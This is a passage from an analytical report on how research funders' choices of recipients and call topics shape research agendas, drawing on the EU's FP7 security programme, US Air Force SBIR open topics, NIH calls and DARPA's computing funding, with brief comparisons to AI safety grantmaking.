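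A new Security Advisory Group then helped set the agenda for each year's calls. In 2007, five of its 20 experts worked for organisations affiliated to the European Organisation for Security, the industry's main lobby group. After the Commission renewed the membership in 2010, seven of the 22 did. TNO, the Swedish Defence Research Institute and Germany's Fraunhofer, a large network of applied research institutes, also had seats, as did several police forces and interior ministries. A committee of national officials approved the final text of the calls. *NeoConOpticon*, a 2009 report by Statewatch and the Transnational Institute, called the arrangement a structural conflict of interest, because nothing properly separated the people designing the programme from those who would apply for its grants.

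### Who received the money

Statewatch puts the amount that went to companies at almost €552 million, or some 40% of the €1.4 billion budget that the EU announced. An evaluation by Simmonds and colleagues, using the Commission's grants database, found €578 million, or 46% of the €1.263 billion that the EU contracted. The percentages differ mainly because they use different totals; Statewatch's €552 million would be 44% of the contracted sum. The evaluation's percentage is the better guide to who received the money, since no recipient had the part that the EU never contracted.

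The table gives the evaluation's figures. A participation is one organisation's place in one project, so an organisation in five projects counts five times.

| Type of recipient | EU money | Share of money | Share of participations in surveillance and border security | Share of participations in security and society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | €578 million | 46% | 58% | 24% |
| (of which small and medium-sized) | €263 million | 21% | 26% | 15% |
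| Research organisations | €340 million | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Universities | €257 million | 20% | 14% | 39% |
| Public bodies | €64 million | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Other | €24 million | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Small and medium-sized firms received almost half of the money that went to companies. Larger companies, including those outside defence, received about €315 million, which was a quarter of all the funding and slightly less than research organisations received.

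Fraunhofer received the most, €51.5 million for its part in 85 projects, or about 4% of the programme. The Swedish Defence Research Institute received €31.8 million and TNO €30 million, both more than any company. Among companies, Thales received the most, €28.5 million, followed by Selex, a Finmeccanica subsidiary, with €23.2 million. Airbus received €14.2 million, Indra €12.3 million and BAE Systems €6 million. The summary of *Market Forces* attributes the €14.2 million to BAE Systems, but its detailed list has separate entries for Airbus and BAE Systems and is more likely to be right.

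Five of the eight companies in the Group of Personalities, the programme's original advisers, are among the ten largest corporate recipients, if Selex counts as Finmeccanica. Together they received €84 million, which is 15% of the money that went to companies and just under 7% of the whole programme. The other three, Siemens, Diehl and Ericsson, are not in the top ten, so each received at most the €5.7 million that went to the tenth company. All eight together therefore received at most about 8% of the programme.

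This is hard to reconcile with the best-known criticism of the programme. A study for the European Parliament (2010) assessed the "public-private dialogue" on security research and the projects that FP7 had funded by then. As quoted in Statewatch's *The European Security Industrial Complex*, the study concluded that the main beneficiaries were mostly the large defence companies that had helped to define the research. That may have been true of the early projects. Over the full seven years, those companies received a lot of money, but most of the funding went to other recipients.

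The programme favoured companies compared with other EU research. They made up 43% of participations, against 35% in the Cooperation Programme, the part of FP7 that included the security theme. They also received 23% more money per participation than companies did in the Cooperation Programme as a whole. Universities made up 21% of participations, against 32%. Some of this difference surely comes from the kind of work involved, since building a demonstration system costs more than writing a study.

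Of the 1,824 organisations that took part, 65% joined only one project, while the 53 that joined eight or more accounted for 23% of all participations. As with Oxford's British grants, repeat participation does not establish lock-in, since one participant, Fraunhofer, has many institutes working on different subjects.

### What the programme studied

Crisis response received 23% of the money, infrastructure 20%, the protection of citizens 19%, surveillance and border security 17%, and security and society 9%. Surveillance and border projects made up only 10% of the projects, so they were more expensive than average.

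TALOS, which received €13 million, tried to develop a robot to patrol borders. Its partners included Israel Aerospace Industries and a Polish robot manufacturer. The official review admitted that the robot might be too complex for border agencies to use. INDECT received €11 million to build software that would detect threats and "abnormal behaviour" automatically. A more modest project dealt with graffiti on trains. The programme also funded quite different work, including COMPOSITE, which studied how police forces manage change, and DRIVER, a €46 million crisis-management project whose 37 partners included emergency authorities, industry and researchers.

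Interviewees told Simmonds and colleagues that the programme had several gaps. One was societal resilience, meaning how well communities cope with a disaster and recover without waiting for rescue. Another was the danger that terrorists might use drones, even though the programme funded drones for surveillance. Academics wanted more basic research and thought the emphasis on short-term, applied projects suited companies and end users better than it suited them. The evaluation also found that the programme had not worked closely with individual citizens to define its agenda.

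The Parliament's two studies were harsher. The 2010 study found that a large proportion of projects developed surveillance technology, with too little thought about how it would affect the people under surveillance. It attributed this to the concerns of both security agencies and industry. The second, *Review of Security Measures in the 7th Research Framework Programme FP7 2007-2013* (2014), assessed how far the research served citizens and helped to build a common area of fundamental rights. It concluded that the research had only partly addressed citizens' concerns and had mainly served industry. Both studies drew conclusions about the programme's priorities, but neither shows what those priorities would have been if companies had stayed out of the planning.

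The evaluation's figures do allow a rough answer to a narrower question: how much the mix of recipients mattered once the calls were published. Companies and universities tended to work on different subjects. About 24% of universities' participations were in security and society, compared with 7% of companies'. Surveillance and border security accounted for 8% of universities' participations and 17% of companies'.

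If the security theme had had the same mix of recipients as the whole Cooperation Programme, it would have had fewer companies and public bodies and more universities. Its agenda would have changed only slightly, assuming each type of recipient kept its own pattern of topics. By the formula introduced earlier, security and society would have risen from about 13% of participations to a little over 14%, and surveillance and border security would have fallen by about one percentage point.

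The calculation counts participations instead of euros and assumes that universities would have kept choosing the same topics. Still, the result makes sense, because the calls specified the topics. Recipients could choose which calls to answer but had little influence over how many there were in each area. Any large effect companies had on the agenda would have come earlier, through the advice that went into the programme and the calls.

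### Influence or shared aims?

The best defence of the companies' heavy involvement is that it followed from the EU's stated aim of building a European security industry. The 2006 decision that established FP7 listed the industry's competitiveness among the objectives of the security theme, alongside protecting citizens and respecting fundamental rights. It would have been odd to design the programme without asking the industry what it could make. Governments are also the main customers for much of this technology, and a company may reasonably hesitate to develop a detector that only a few border agencies will buy.

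Police forces and interior ministries wanted technology too. They sat on the advisory groups, and the calls expected projects to include the people who would use the results. Public bodies made up 11% of participations, about twice their share in the Cooperation Programme. One person told Simmonds and colleagues that it was the member states that had too much influence over the content.

An episode from 2011 supports that view. The Commission proposed to merge security research into a broader theme on "inclusive, innovative and secure societies" in the next programme, Horizon 2020. National officials and members of the Parliament rejected the idea. Some of those members had close connections with the industry, according to Statewatch, but the national governments had their own reasons to want better border surveillance.

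The programme also responded to criticism. About 25% of security proposals went through a full ethics review, compared with 10% across FP7. Some participants found this a bureaucratic exercise that changed nothing, while others said it made them think harder about a project's design. Research on security and society also grew. The evaluation's breakdown of the calls lists only coordination and support work in this area in the early years, with ordinary research projects appearing in 2012 and 2013. Statewatch doubted that more research on rights could offset the rest of the programme, and wanted different priorities throughout. This objection is fair, because projects that develop surveillance technology don't have to change their designs in response to a separate study of privacy.

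The programme produced few signs of industrial success, which weakens the industrial defence. Of the first 61 projects that the evaluators could assess fully, only seven had registered any intellectual property. They reported ten patent applications between them, or one for every €16.3 million of EU money. These were the earliest and shortest projects, so later ones may have done better. But companies complained that products in parts of the security business take two or three years to develop, while an EU project takes about five years from planning the call to finishing the work. The clearest benefit was that companies and research institutes got to know the public agencies that might buy from them, which is valuable to a company but less obviously so to the public.

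When the evaluators surveyed the programme's participants, 71% said that improving the security industry's competitiveness was relevant to the industry's needs, and 17% said that it was relevant to citizens. Several national representatives thought the programme's two aims were sometimes in tension. They suspected that industry came first because the Commission's enterprise department ran the programme.

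If a company and a ministry both want border sensors, the programme will fund them whether or not the company has a seat on the advisory group. To find influence, we need to look at cases where the two wanted different things. The Group of Personalities lost two such disagreements, over the size of the budget and over military research. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a company's expert joined the advisory group, a topic that no ministry had requested then entered the calls, and the company won the money for it. Early drafts of the calls and the minutes of meetings could reveal such cases.

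Changes in membership offer another test of influence. The Commission renewed the Security Advisory Group in 2010, so some organisations gained or lost a seat partway through the programme. If their success in winning funding rose when they gained a seat and fell when they lost one, while that of similar organisations did not change, influence would be the most likely explanation. The totals for all seven years cannot show this because they don't separate results from before and after the change.

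The available evidence suggests that the companies had a moderate effect on the outline of the programme. They helped to frame security as a set of technologies to develop, and won a permanent role in advising on what came next. However, governments already believed much of what the companies told them.

### Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe

Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020, had €1.7 billion for security research. The advisory group continued as the Protection and Security Advisory Group. Its chair in 2017 was Alberto de Benedictis, who had long been a senior employee of Finmeccanica and had also chaired the defence industry's European lobby group. According to Statewatch, the Commission chose him because it wanted industry more involved in the programme's direction. Other members came from Airbus, Europol and the Dutch police. Industry went further in cybersecurity, where a public-private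 partnership gave a body led by the industry's main lobby group considerable influence over the research agenda.

By December 2016 Atos, a French IT company, had received €6.5 million for 15 projects, and Thales had received €4.6 million for nine. Research institutes again did well. Societal resilience, which people had found lacking in FP7, now had a firm place on the agenda. Industry's formal role grew alongside the programme's interest in social questions, which suggests that one need not displace the other.

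Horizon Europe followed in 2021 and kept civil security as one of its main subject areas. The consultation on its latest plan reached a far wider group than the one that met in 2003, but a company with full-time staff in Brussels can send more detailed suggestions than a citizen or a small charity.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034, with a budget of €175 billion. The proposal would tie part of the research programme closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund, which would also cover security, defence and space. The link between research and industrial policy began with the legal basis of a €65 million pilot, and it would become much more explicit if governments and the Parliament accepted the proposal.

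### The second group and military research

The Commission used the same method again for military research, which the EU had previously left to its members. A second Group of Personalities reported in February 2016 and argued for an EU-funded defence research programme. *European military industry*, by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, counts nine industry representatives among the second group's 16 members and none from civil society. Two of the nine came from the research organisations TNO and Fraunhofer, so companies held seven seats. Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica, Indra and TNO had also been in the first group.

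In the EU's first military research budgets, from 2017 to 2020, 15 companies and research centres received 52% of the funds, and six of the 15 had been members of the 2016 group. Funding was far more concentrated than in FP7's security theme, where the ten largest corporate recipients together received about 10%.

Military research would be concentrated even without the advisory group, because few organisations in Europe can build a missile or a combat aircraft. A Commission looking for expert advice would turn to the same few that were bound to win many of the contracts. The nine other large recipients had no seat on the group. The group may have affected whether the budget existed at all. If so, its members gained mainly because there was now money to compete for, and other defence companies gained too.

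### Advisory bodies in AI safety

The closest equivalent in AI safety is the advisory board of the UK's Alignment Project, which also has a few members with ties to AI companies. But the large AI companies give money to that fund, whereas the companies that advised on the EU programme then applied to it for money. Yoshua Bengio is the only adviser whose organisation clearly won a grant, and that organisation is a non-profit he founded.

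The Systemic AI Safety Grants involved industry later in the process, through the chair of the expert panel. A panel chair can affect which proposals win, but by then the call has already set what applicants may propose.

AI companies can also influence the agenda without sitting on a committee, through the lists of research problems that the Alignment Project recommends to applicants. These lists may affect what people propose as much as an advisory board does, though anyone can read them and disagree.

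## When the call sets the topic and when the recipient does

In the EU's security programme the Commission chose the topics, so nobody can tell what the same companies would have studied if free to choose. The US Air Force has offered small firms competitions with specified topics and open competitions at the same time. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) uses Air Force records to compare firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one. It is the best available evidence on how much depends on the recipient and how much on the call.

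### Specified and open topics at the Air Force

The awards belong to the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982. Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must reserve 3.2% of that money for the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A Phase 1 award pays a firm to work out whether an idea is feasible. Winners can then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to build a prototype.

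The Air Force has traditionally specified what it wants in great detail. Under one topic, firms had to propose an affordable, durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Most of these topics come from the Air Force's own research laboratory. In May 2018 the Air Force added an open topic, under which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. Officials hoped to hear about uses they hadn't thought of, and to attract firms that had never worked for the military.

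Each round of competitions now had one open topic and many specified ones (61 in the second round of 2019). A specified topic drew about 14 applicants and had two or three winners, while an open topic drew about 275 and had 147. Open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine. If only the money mattered, specified awards should have helped their winners more.

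The two kinds of topic attracted somewhat different firms. Howell and colleagues found that 9.7% of applicants to open topics had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% of applicants to specified topics. Applicants to open topics were also more likely to be based near San Francisco, Boston or New York, and less likely to have had a military contract. They had 18 employees on average, while applicants to specified topics had 23.

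### Comparing firms on either side of the line

Winners of a competition usually do better afterwards than losers, but they were probably better to begin with. A regression discontinuity reduces this problem by comparing firms just above and just below the cutoff for an award. Suppose a topic has money for three awards and the top five applicants score 27, 25, 24, 23 and 20. The firm with 24 wins and the firm with 23 does not, although a one-point difference is weak evidence that the winner is the better firm. If, over hundreds of topics, firms just above the cutoff go on to do much better than firms just below it, the award is the most likely reason.

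The method fails if someone can push a favoured firm above the funding cutoff. That would be difficult at the Air Force, where three officials independently score applications for technology, team and commercial potential, and the budget determines the cutoff. Four-fifths of applicants either lost despite outscoring a winner on one criterion or won despite scoring below a loser on one. Howell and colleagues also compared the lowest-scoring winners with the highest-scoring losers on 11 characteristics, such as age, size and earlier patents, separately for open and specified topics. Only one of the 22 comparisons showed a clear difference, about as many as chance would produce.

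The full data cover 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019, with gaps because an accident in 2016 destroyed some of the records. The main analysis uses 2,283 proposals from 2017 to 2019, all by firms that had never won an SBIR award. (Howell and colleagues describe these as 2,283 different firms, though a table in their appendix counts 1,938.)

Leaving out the details, they estimated this equation:

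Y = α + β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + controls

Y is 1 if the firm later achieves some result, such as a patent, and 0 otherwise. Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 for open topics and 0 for specified ones. The controls include each firm's score, its distance from the line and the topic it applied to, so the regression compares firms only with others in the same competition. β₁ is the effect of winning a specified award, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one.

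For later military contracts, β₁ is −0.086 and β₂ is 0.200. An open award therefore raised the chance of a contract by their sum, 11.4 percentage points.

### What the awards changed

These contracts are outside the SBIR programme. Howell and colleagues treat them as a sign that the military has adopted a firm's technology, because it needs one to put SBIR research to use. The table gives the effects on contracts and four other outcomes, in percentage points.

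| Result after the award decision | Average for all applicants | Effect of a specified award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Here, a highly original patent is one that draws on earlier patents from an unusually wide range of fields. Open awards improved a firm's chances of every measured outcome except further SBIR awards, which were the only outcome that specified awards made more likely.

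The estimates are imprecise. For military contracts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between open and specified awards runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points, so open awards almost certainly did more, but how much more is unclear. The main sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from specified awards. The full data, which cover all the proposals since 2003, come closer to ruling it out. There, the estimated effect of a specified award on the chance of a contract is −2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5.

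The size of the effects also depends on which firms the sample includes. The 2023 revision of the working paper by Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) used a broader sample and estimated the effect of an open award at 9.8 points for military contracts and 6 points for venture capital. The effects had the same direction as in the narrower sample, but the one for venture capital was half as large.

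Howell and colleagues think the $50,000 award changes a firm's prospects mainly by serving as an introduction. A firm uses it to find a part of the military that might buy its product, and can then mention that possible customer to investors. It also has a fair chance of a Phase 2 award, which averages about $830,000. Anduril, a military technology company founded in 2017, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril is an exceptional case, and with its private backing it might have succeeded without the award.

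### The firm or the call?

Open topics attracted more firms with investors and fewer with military experience. Perhaps these firms were the best able to profit from an award, in which case the Air Force could have got the same results by inviting them to work on specified topics.

Howell and colleagues found little support for this. They adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, using the text of the proposals to sort the technologies into 25 classes. The adjustment reduced the gap between open and specified awards in later military contracts only from 20 points to 18.6.

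They also split the firms by age and size. The gap in military contracts was 29 points among firms more than about four years old. Among younger firms it was 16 points and could have been due to chance. Firms with more than about five employees also accounted for most of the gap, so the benefit for military contracts did not come from attracting young start-ups. For venture capital, the gap was 22 points among younger firms and almost nothing among older ones, which makes sense because venture capitalists rarely invest in established engineering contractors.

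The most useful comparison involves 507 firms that applied to specified topics before 2018 and later to an open one. They were older and larger than the typical open applicant, and more than half had already won an SBIR award. Winning an open award raised their chance of a military contract by about 16 percentage points and of a patent by about 11, although the patent result is only weakly significant. These gains suggest that open topics do more than bring in new kinds of firm. Winning an open award did not make these firms more likely to win further SBIR awards.

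This comparison involved the same kind of firms as before, but their projects differed. A firm can propose its best idea to an open call, but has to offer whatever it has that comes closest when the call specifies a topic. The call therefore determines which part of a firm's agenda receives public money.

Differences among the specified topics show the same pattern. Howell and colleagues measured how varied the proposals for each topic were, and treated topics with more varied proposals as less specific. One of the narrowest was a modification to a model of metal fatigue in landing gear, and one of the broadest was a wearable device for detecting chemical hazards. Winning an award on a narrower topic lowered a firm's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points, while winning one on a broader topic raised it by about 4. Firms applying to broad and narrow topics were very similar in age,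 size and past success. However, the measure of breadth depends on what firms proposed, so a topic may look broad because its applicants had unusually varied ideas.

An unmeasured difference between the firms, such as ambition, could still explain part of the gap. Howell and colleagues estimated that if unmeasured differences mattered as much as the measured ones, they would account for at most about half of the gap in military contracts and venture capital. The 2023 version of the working paper added a comparison with two other military programmes that had attracted similar firms through faster contracts and visits to start-up hubs, but still specified topics. Open awards had larger effects than awards from those programmes.

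An effect of the call is therefore easily mistaken for an effect of the recipients. Suppose an AI safety fund replaces its specified calls with an open one. Start-ups go from 20% of the money to 60%, and deployment-stage research goes from 10% of the fund's work to 40%. The new recipients would not explain this shift if deployment-stage research also rose from 10% to 40% of the universities' work, because the fund would then have seen the same change with its old recipients.

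### Lock-in

Unlike counts of repeat winners, a regression discontinuity can establish lock-in, because it compares firms just above and just below the funding cutoff, which are about equally strong.

In the main Air Force sample, a specified award raised the chance of winning at least two more SBIR awards by 9.3 percentage points, three times the average, though this result is only weakly significant. Across 14,743 proposals from 2003 to 2016, a specified award raised that chance by 5.7 points, and this result is highly significant. But lock-in explains only part of the repetition. About 24% of the proposals in those years came from firms that later won at least two more awards, and most of those firms would probably have done so even if they had narrowly lost the first time.

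Open awards showed no lock-in, though the programme was new and the difference from specified awards was only weakly significant. It is also unclear whether narrow topics cause lock-in, because the effect was no weaker for the broader specified topics. Howell and colleagues suggest reputation and dedicated staff as possible causes. A firm that has won once knows how to write the next application and may have hired someone to do it.

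Lock-in would mean that an early choice of recipients also affects the research agenda in later rounds. However, Howell and colleagues counted awards and did not track topics, so the repeat winners may have kept their old subjects or switched to whatever the Air Force's calls asked for.

American politicians have worried about this for years and call firms that live on such awards "SBIR mills". During the 2010s, only 20 to 25% of the Defense Department's Phase 1 money went to firms that had won nothing from the department in the previous three years. An April 2026 law renewed the programme after a six-month lapse and requires agencies, from the 2027 fiscal year, to limit how many proposals a firm can submit. In *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*, the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the limits as a compromise over the mills. According to the American Institute of Physics,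 Congress left out a stricter proposal, a lifetime cap of $75 million per company. The limits will restrain firms that apply for everything, but a past winner will keep whatever advantage it has in each application it submits.

### The cost of moving a scientist to a new topic

The Air Force study concerns what firms achieved after an award. The best estimate of how readily researchers change their subject to get one comes from Myers, who studied US medical research and found that scientists mostly apply to calls close to what they already do.

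The National Institutes of Health (NIH) takes most applications through open competitions but sometimes sets money aside for a specified topic. To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's earlier publications, Myers used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine also uses to compare documents. It gives two documents, a and b, the score

Sim(a, b) = Σ_j (w_ja × w_jb), where w_jx = λ_jx × √(1/f_j)

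Here j is a subject that a document might mention, λ_jx rises with the number of times document x mentions it, and f_j is how common the subject is in the whole literature. Both weights contain the square root, so each shared subject counts in inverse proportion to how common it is. A rare virus that both papers mention adds 100 times as much to the score as a shared term that is 100 times more common, as "infection" might be.

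Myers then modelled scientists as deciding whether to apply by weighing the money they could expect against the cost of entering the competition, which rises as the call gets further from their earlier work. The model also accounts for rivals, because a call that suits many scientists gives each of them a smaller chance of winning. By comparing how strongly scientists responded to money and to similarity, Myers could estimate how much money would offset that distance. According to the 2018 version of the study, moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

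One standard deviation is a fairly short distance, as an example in the appendix shows. For a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project of average distance, one standard deviation further away, would be a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the team would need the prospect of four times as much money to prefer the DNA vaccine project, though the two projects would look nearly the same to an outsider.

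This may overstate how reluctant scientists are. NIH staff told Myers that they often use specified calls to fill gaps in their funding, which tend to be in subjects that scientists have avoided. If the largest sums go to the least popular subjects, the results will understate how much money affects what scientists choose to study. Pressure from Congress may have the opposite effect, since it tends to favour diseases with strong scientific prospects as well as a heavy burden on patients.

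Specified calls may still be worth the extra money, since Myers estimates that they attract more productive scientists. The evidence on the Air Force's specified topics is much less favorable, perhaps partly because those topics were narrower. After the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, for instance, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for measures against a range of pathogens. A virologist could answer that call without changing their research much. The US Department of Energy's SBIR topics are also fairly broad, often covering a whole branch of the energy industry, and earlier work by Howell found that its awards had strong positive effects. But the department also chooses more newcomers than the military does, so breadth may not fully explain the difference.

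### Choosing recipients and choosing topics

Because it is so hard for researchers to change topics, a funder that runs an open call largely chooses topics by choosing recipients. A call that specifies a topic also affects who receives the money, because people who already work on related topics are likelier to apply. *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (Lorsch, 2026) gives this as one reason the NIH cut its active calls from more than 800 to fewer than 500 during 2025. Early-career researchers and organisations with few resources may be unable to change direction quickly enough to answer a narrow call. A large laboratory can more easily assign someone to the new topic, so narrow calls may favour incumbents even when the funder doesn't intend this.

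The same grant terms can also affect recipients differently. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A funder that wants riskier research would gain little by offering five-year grants to researchers who need to find a permanent job within three years.

AI safety funders' calls vary widely in breadth. The European Commission's tender for help with assessing general-purpose models fixed the task, so replacing one capable bidder with another would probably change the methods more than the subject. The Alignment Project left far more to its applicants, so its choice of recipients had more influence on what research it funded. AI researchers can change topics without buying laboratory instruments, but their knowledge and taste also tie them to a topic, and a mathematician who likes proofs may find switching as hard as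 a virologist would.

The Air Force results apply less directly to AI safety. Half the firms in the main sample had five employees or fewer, so the study is a poor guide to how a large AI company or a university would respond to an open call. The study also measured commercial results, and a good method for detecting deception in AI models might never lead to a patent or attract an investor. Its inventors might prefer to give it away. Open awards seem to have worked partly because the military was a possible customer with an enormous budget, whereas few funders of AI safety research intend to buy what their recipients produce.

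There seems to be no comparable study of AI safety grants. The Alignment Project has some of the necessary records, because its panel scored 101 shortlisted proposals and the fund supported 60. A researcher could compare what the teams just above and just below the funding cutoff published over the next three years, and see whether the grant changed their topics. But the co-funders could apply their own criteria, so there may have been no single cutoff. The sample is also small. If half of the teams achieved a given result, a comparison of all 60 funded teams with all 41 unfunded ones would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and a comparison of only the teams near the cutoff would be less precise. Repeating the Air Force test for AI safety would require several funders to pool their scores, including those of rejected applicants.

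## What happened when DARPA changed whom it paid

The Air Force study compares individual firms, so it cannot show what happens when a funder moves much of its budget from one type of recipient to another. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious long-range research for the US military, did this in the early 2000s. Its spending on computer science rose slightly between 2001 and 2004, while the amount that went to universities fell by 43%. DARPA also tightened its milestones and classified more of its work in those years, which makes the effect of changing recipients harder to isolate, but the agency's own figures help to separate the causes.

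### How DARPA picks problems and people

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its roughly 100 programme managers spend about $3 billion a year on "performers", the agency's word for recipients. Most managers leave a job in a university or company to work at DARPA for three to five years. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, a manager needs to convince only two people to fund a project, an office director and the head of the agency. At the National Science Foundation, by contrast, panels of outside experts review each proposal. That brings in more points of view but tends to favour safer ideas, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a hearing on DARPA's changes.

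A DARPA programme starts from something the military cannot yet do. DARPA might ask for a supercomputer that makes its users more productive, for example, rather than for ideas to advance computer science. The programme manager can then hire teams with rival solutions. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs quotes a manager who paid IBM and Lincoln Laboratory to develop competing kinds of silicon chip and "pitted Lincoln against IBM". Both succeeded. Managers check each team against milestones and can stop paying a team that misses them.

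All this should reduce recipients' influence over the agenda. A performer that did well in one programme has no claim to funding from the next, which may concern a different problem, and the manager who liked its work will soon have left. Lock-in should be weaker than in the Air Force's specified topics, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Recipients have more influence before a programme exists, when they can supply ideas to the manager who decides what to fund. In the 1990s Jason Woo, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), showed a DARPA manager a graph with two data points suggesting that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical behaviour in a predictable way. The manager told Woo that two points weren't enough for a programme. Woo faxed over a third the next day, and DARPA sent a little money. The manager also rang a researcher at IBM, who was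 studying the same thing and received about $2 million.

DARPA also brings leading scientists together every summer to suggest research directions, and its managers hold smaller meetings. Fuchs studied one of these, on carbon nanotubes, and found that the scientists attending had never published or patented together. Anyone tracing influence through co-authorship would miss such a meeting.

Hiring also gives outside researchers influence over what DARPA funds. Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, told the House Committee on Science that the agency sometimes finds a person with a promising idea, hires them as a programme manager and funds the idea. The manager later returns to a university or company. Someone hired from an industrial laboratory will know its problems and people better than those of other organisations, even without favouring it.

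### Where the universities' money went

Computing researchers had complained for several years that DARPA was abandoning long-term university research, but their only evidence was anecdotal. *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005) describes how they persuaded a Senate committee to ask DARPA for figures. DARPA had to go through more than 400 projects one by one because it did not budget by discipline.

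DARPA found that its computer science funding had grown from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the amount going to universities had fallen from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% to 21% of the total. IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* reports that universities still received $207 million in 2002, so nearly all of the fall came after that year.

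These figures count only awards that a university led. Tether found that universities had received another $75 million as subcontractors in 2003, across all subjects. Even if all of it had been for computer science, it would not have offset the $91 million fall, and universities presumably had some subcontracts in 2001 as well.

DARPA gave the Senate committee five reasons. One was that classified computing programmes had grown and universities received none of that money. The other four concerned particular programmes, and the agency put figures on them:

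| Programme | To universities, 2001 | To universities, 2004 | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | The programme moved from research to building supercomputers |
| Intelligent software | About $28 million | About $8 million | The tools matured and went into military command systems |
| Information assurance (computer security) | $20 million | $4 million | More of the work became classified |
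| Asymmetric threats (predicting terrorism) | $11–12 million | None | Congress cancelled the programme |

The four losses add up to about $100 million, a little more than the total fall, so universities must have gained roughly $10 million elsewhere. More than half of the losses came from supercomputing, where Sun, IBM, Cray and other manufacturers now received most of the money. By DARPA's account, officials decided to build a machine and then hired companies that could build one, so these commercial incumbents did not cause the programme's shift towards construction.

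That explanation accounts for the old programmes better than for the lack of new ones. Research matures all the time, and a funder can then start new projects with the same universities. Computer scientists made this point to the House Committee on Science and said they had plenty of ideas that nobody would fund.

At the hearing, Tether said instead that DARPA's support for universities as a whole was steady at about $450 million a year, and that computer science had merely lost ground as research became more multidisciplinary. Harsha noticed that this differed somewhat from what the agency had told the Senate. It also fits poorly with later testimony from Tether's successor, Regina Dugan, who looked into the universities' complaints on taking over. Dugan (2010) told Congress that DARPA's funding of US research universities had fallen by about half in real terms between 2001 and 2008. Both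 statements can be true if other subjects lost funding after 2004, but then the decline in computer science was an early part of a wider decline in DARPA's university funding.

### Milestones, secrecy and the change of recipient

Many of the researchers' complaints were about the terms of the funding as much as the amount. The *New York Times* article that made the dispute public, which the House Committee on Science reprinted, gives several examples. Leonard Kleinrock, who had helped develop the forerunner of the internet, turned down a project because DARPA insisted that graduate assistants be American citizens. Edward Lee at Berkeley agreed not to publish a final report, although the data were already widely available. Deborah Estrin at UCLA said DARPA had asked for public links to software from a sensor-network programme to be removed. She had no DARPA funding for the first time in 15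 years.

Tether replied that universities had received $26.1 million from that sensor programme, rather than the planned $18.8 million, and that all their work on it was unclassified. But he also expected defence contractors to take over the next phase, with many of the university researchers working under them, so both sides had a point.

The new milestones would have changed the research even if every recipient had stayed the same, because a project that must show results within a year is poorly suited to an idea that may take three. Fuchs puts the interval between milestones at typically six to nine months, the House Committee on Science puts it at 12 to 18, and Dugan describes annual decisions on whether to continue. At any of these intervals, universities would have difficulty supporting doctoral students, whom they take on for several years, with money that may stop after one. Short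 milestones therefore drove some universities away, so the terms of the grants also affected who received them.

Secrecy may have had less effect on the topic of research than on who could work on it and who could use the results. Tether told the hearing that DARPA had released a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, on a test network. The worm was more destructive than one that had recently spread across the internet, but a new defence stopped it. DARPA kept the method secret so that attackers could not design around it. Tom Leighton, a co-founder of the internet company Akamai, objected that a secret defence was no use to the civilian networks that needed it. University researchers might well have studied the same problem, and Tether was right that classified research can be long-term.

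The change that came closest to altering only the recipient was a rule about who could lead a team. Fuchs found that many of DARPA's calls under Tether barred universities and small start-ups from bidding on their own and made them join teams with large, established suppliers. Some university groups therefore stayed in DARPA's programmes but answered to a company that had to deliver a working system. According to Dugan, the contractor's obligations passed down to them, including limits on foreign nationals, export controls and review before publication. Changing the lead recipient could thus bring in the other restrictions, which is one reason the three are so hard to separate.

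Fuchs comes closest to showing how this changed the work. The study draws on more than 50 interviews with managers, companies and academics about four semiconductor technologies, two funded in the 1990s and two under Tether. Managers used much the same methods in both periods, talking to researchers, running workshops, and giving new ideas a credibility that persuaded companies to invest. But in the 1990s they mostly connected academic scientists around new directions, whereas after 2001 they mostly got suppliers, start-ups and academics to fit their technologies together. This looks like a shift from finding ideas towards making them work. The evidence comes from only one DARPA office, though, and one of the later technologies, using light to move data around chips, was not a safe, short-term investment.

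### Did the topics change?

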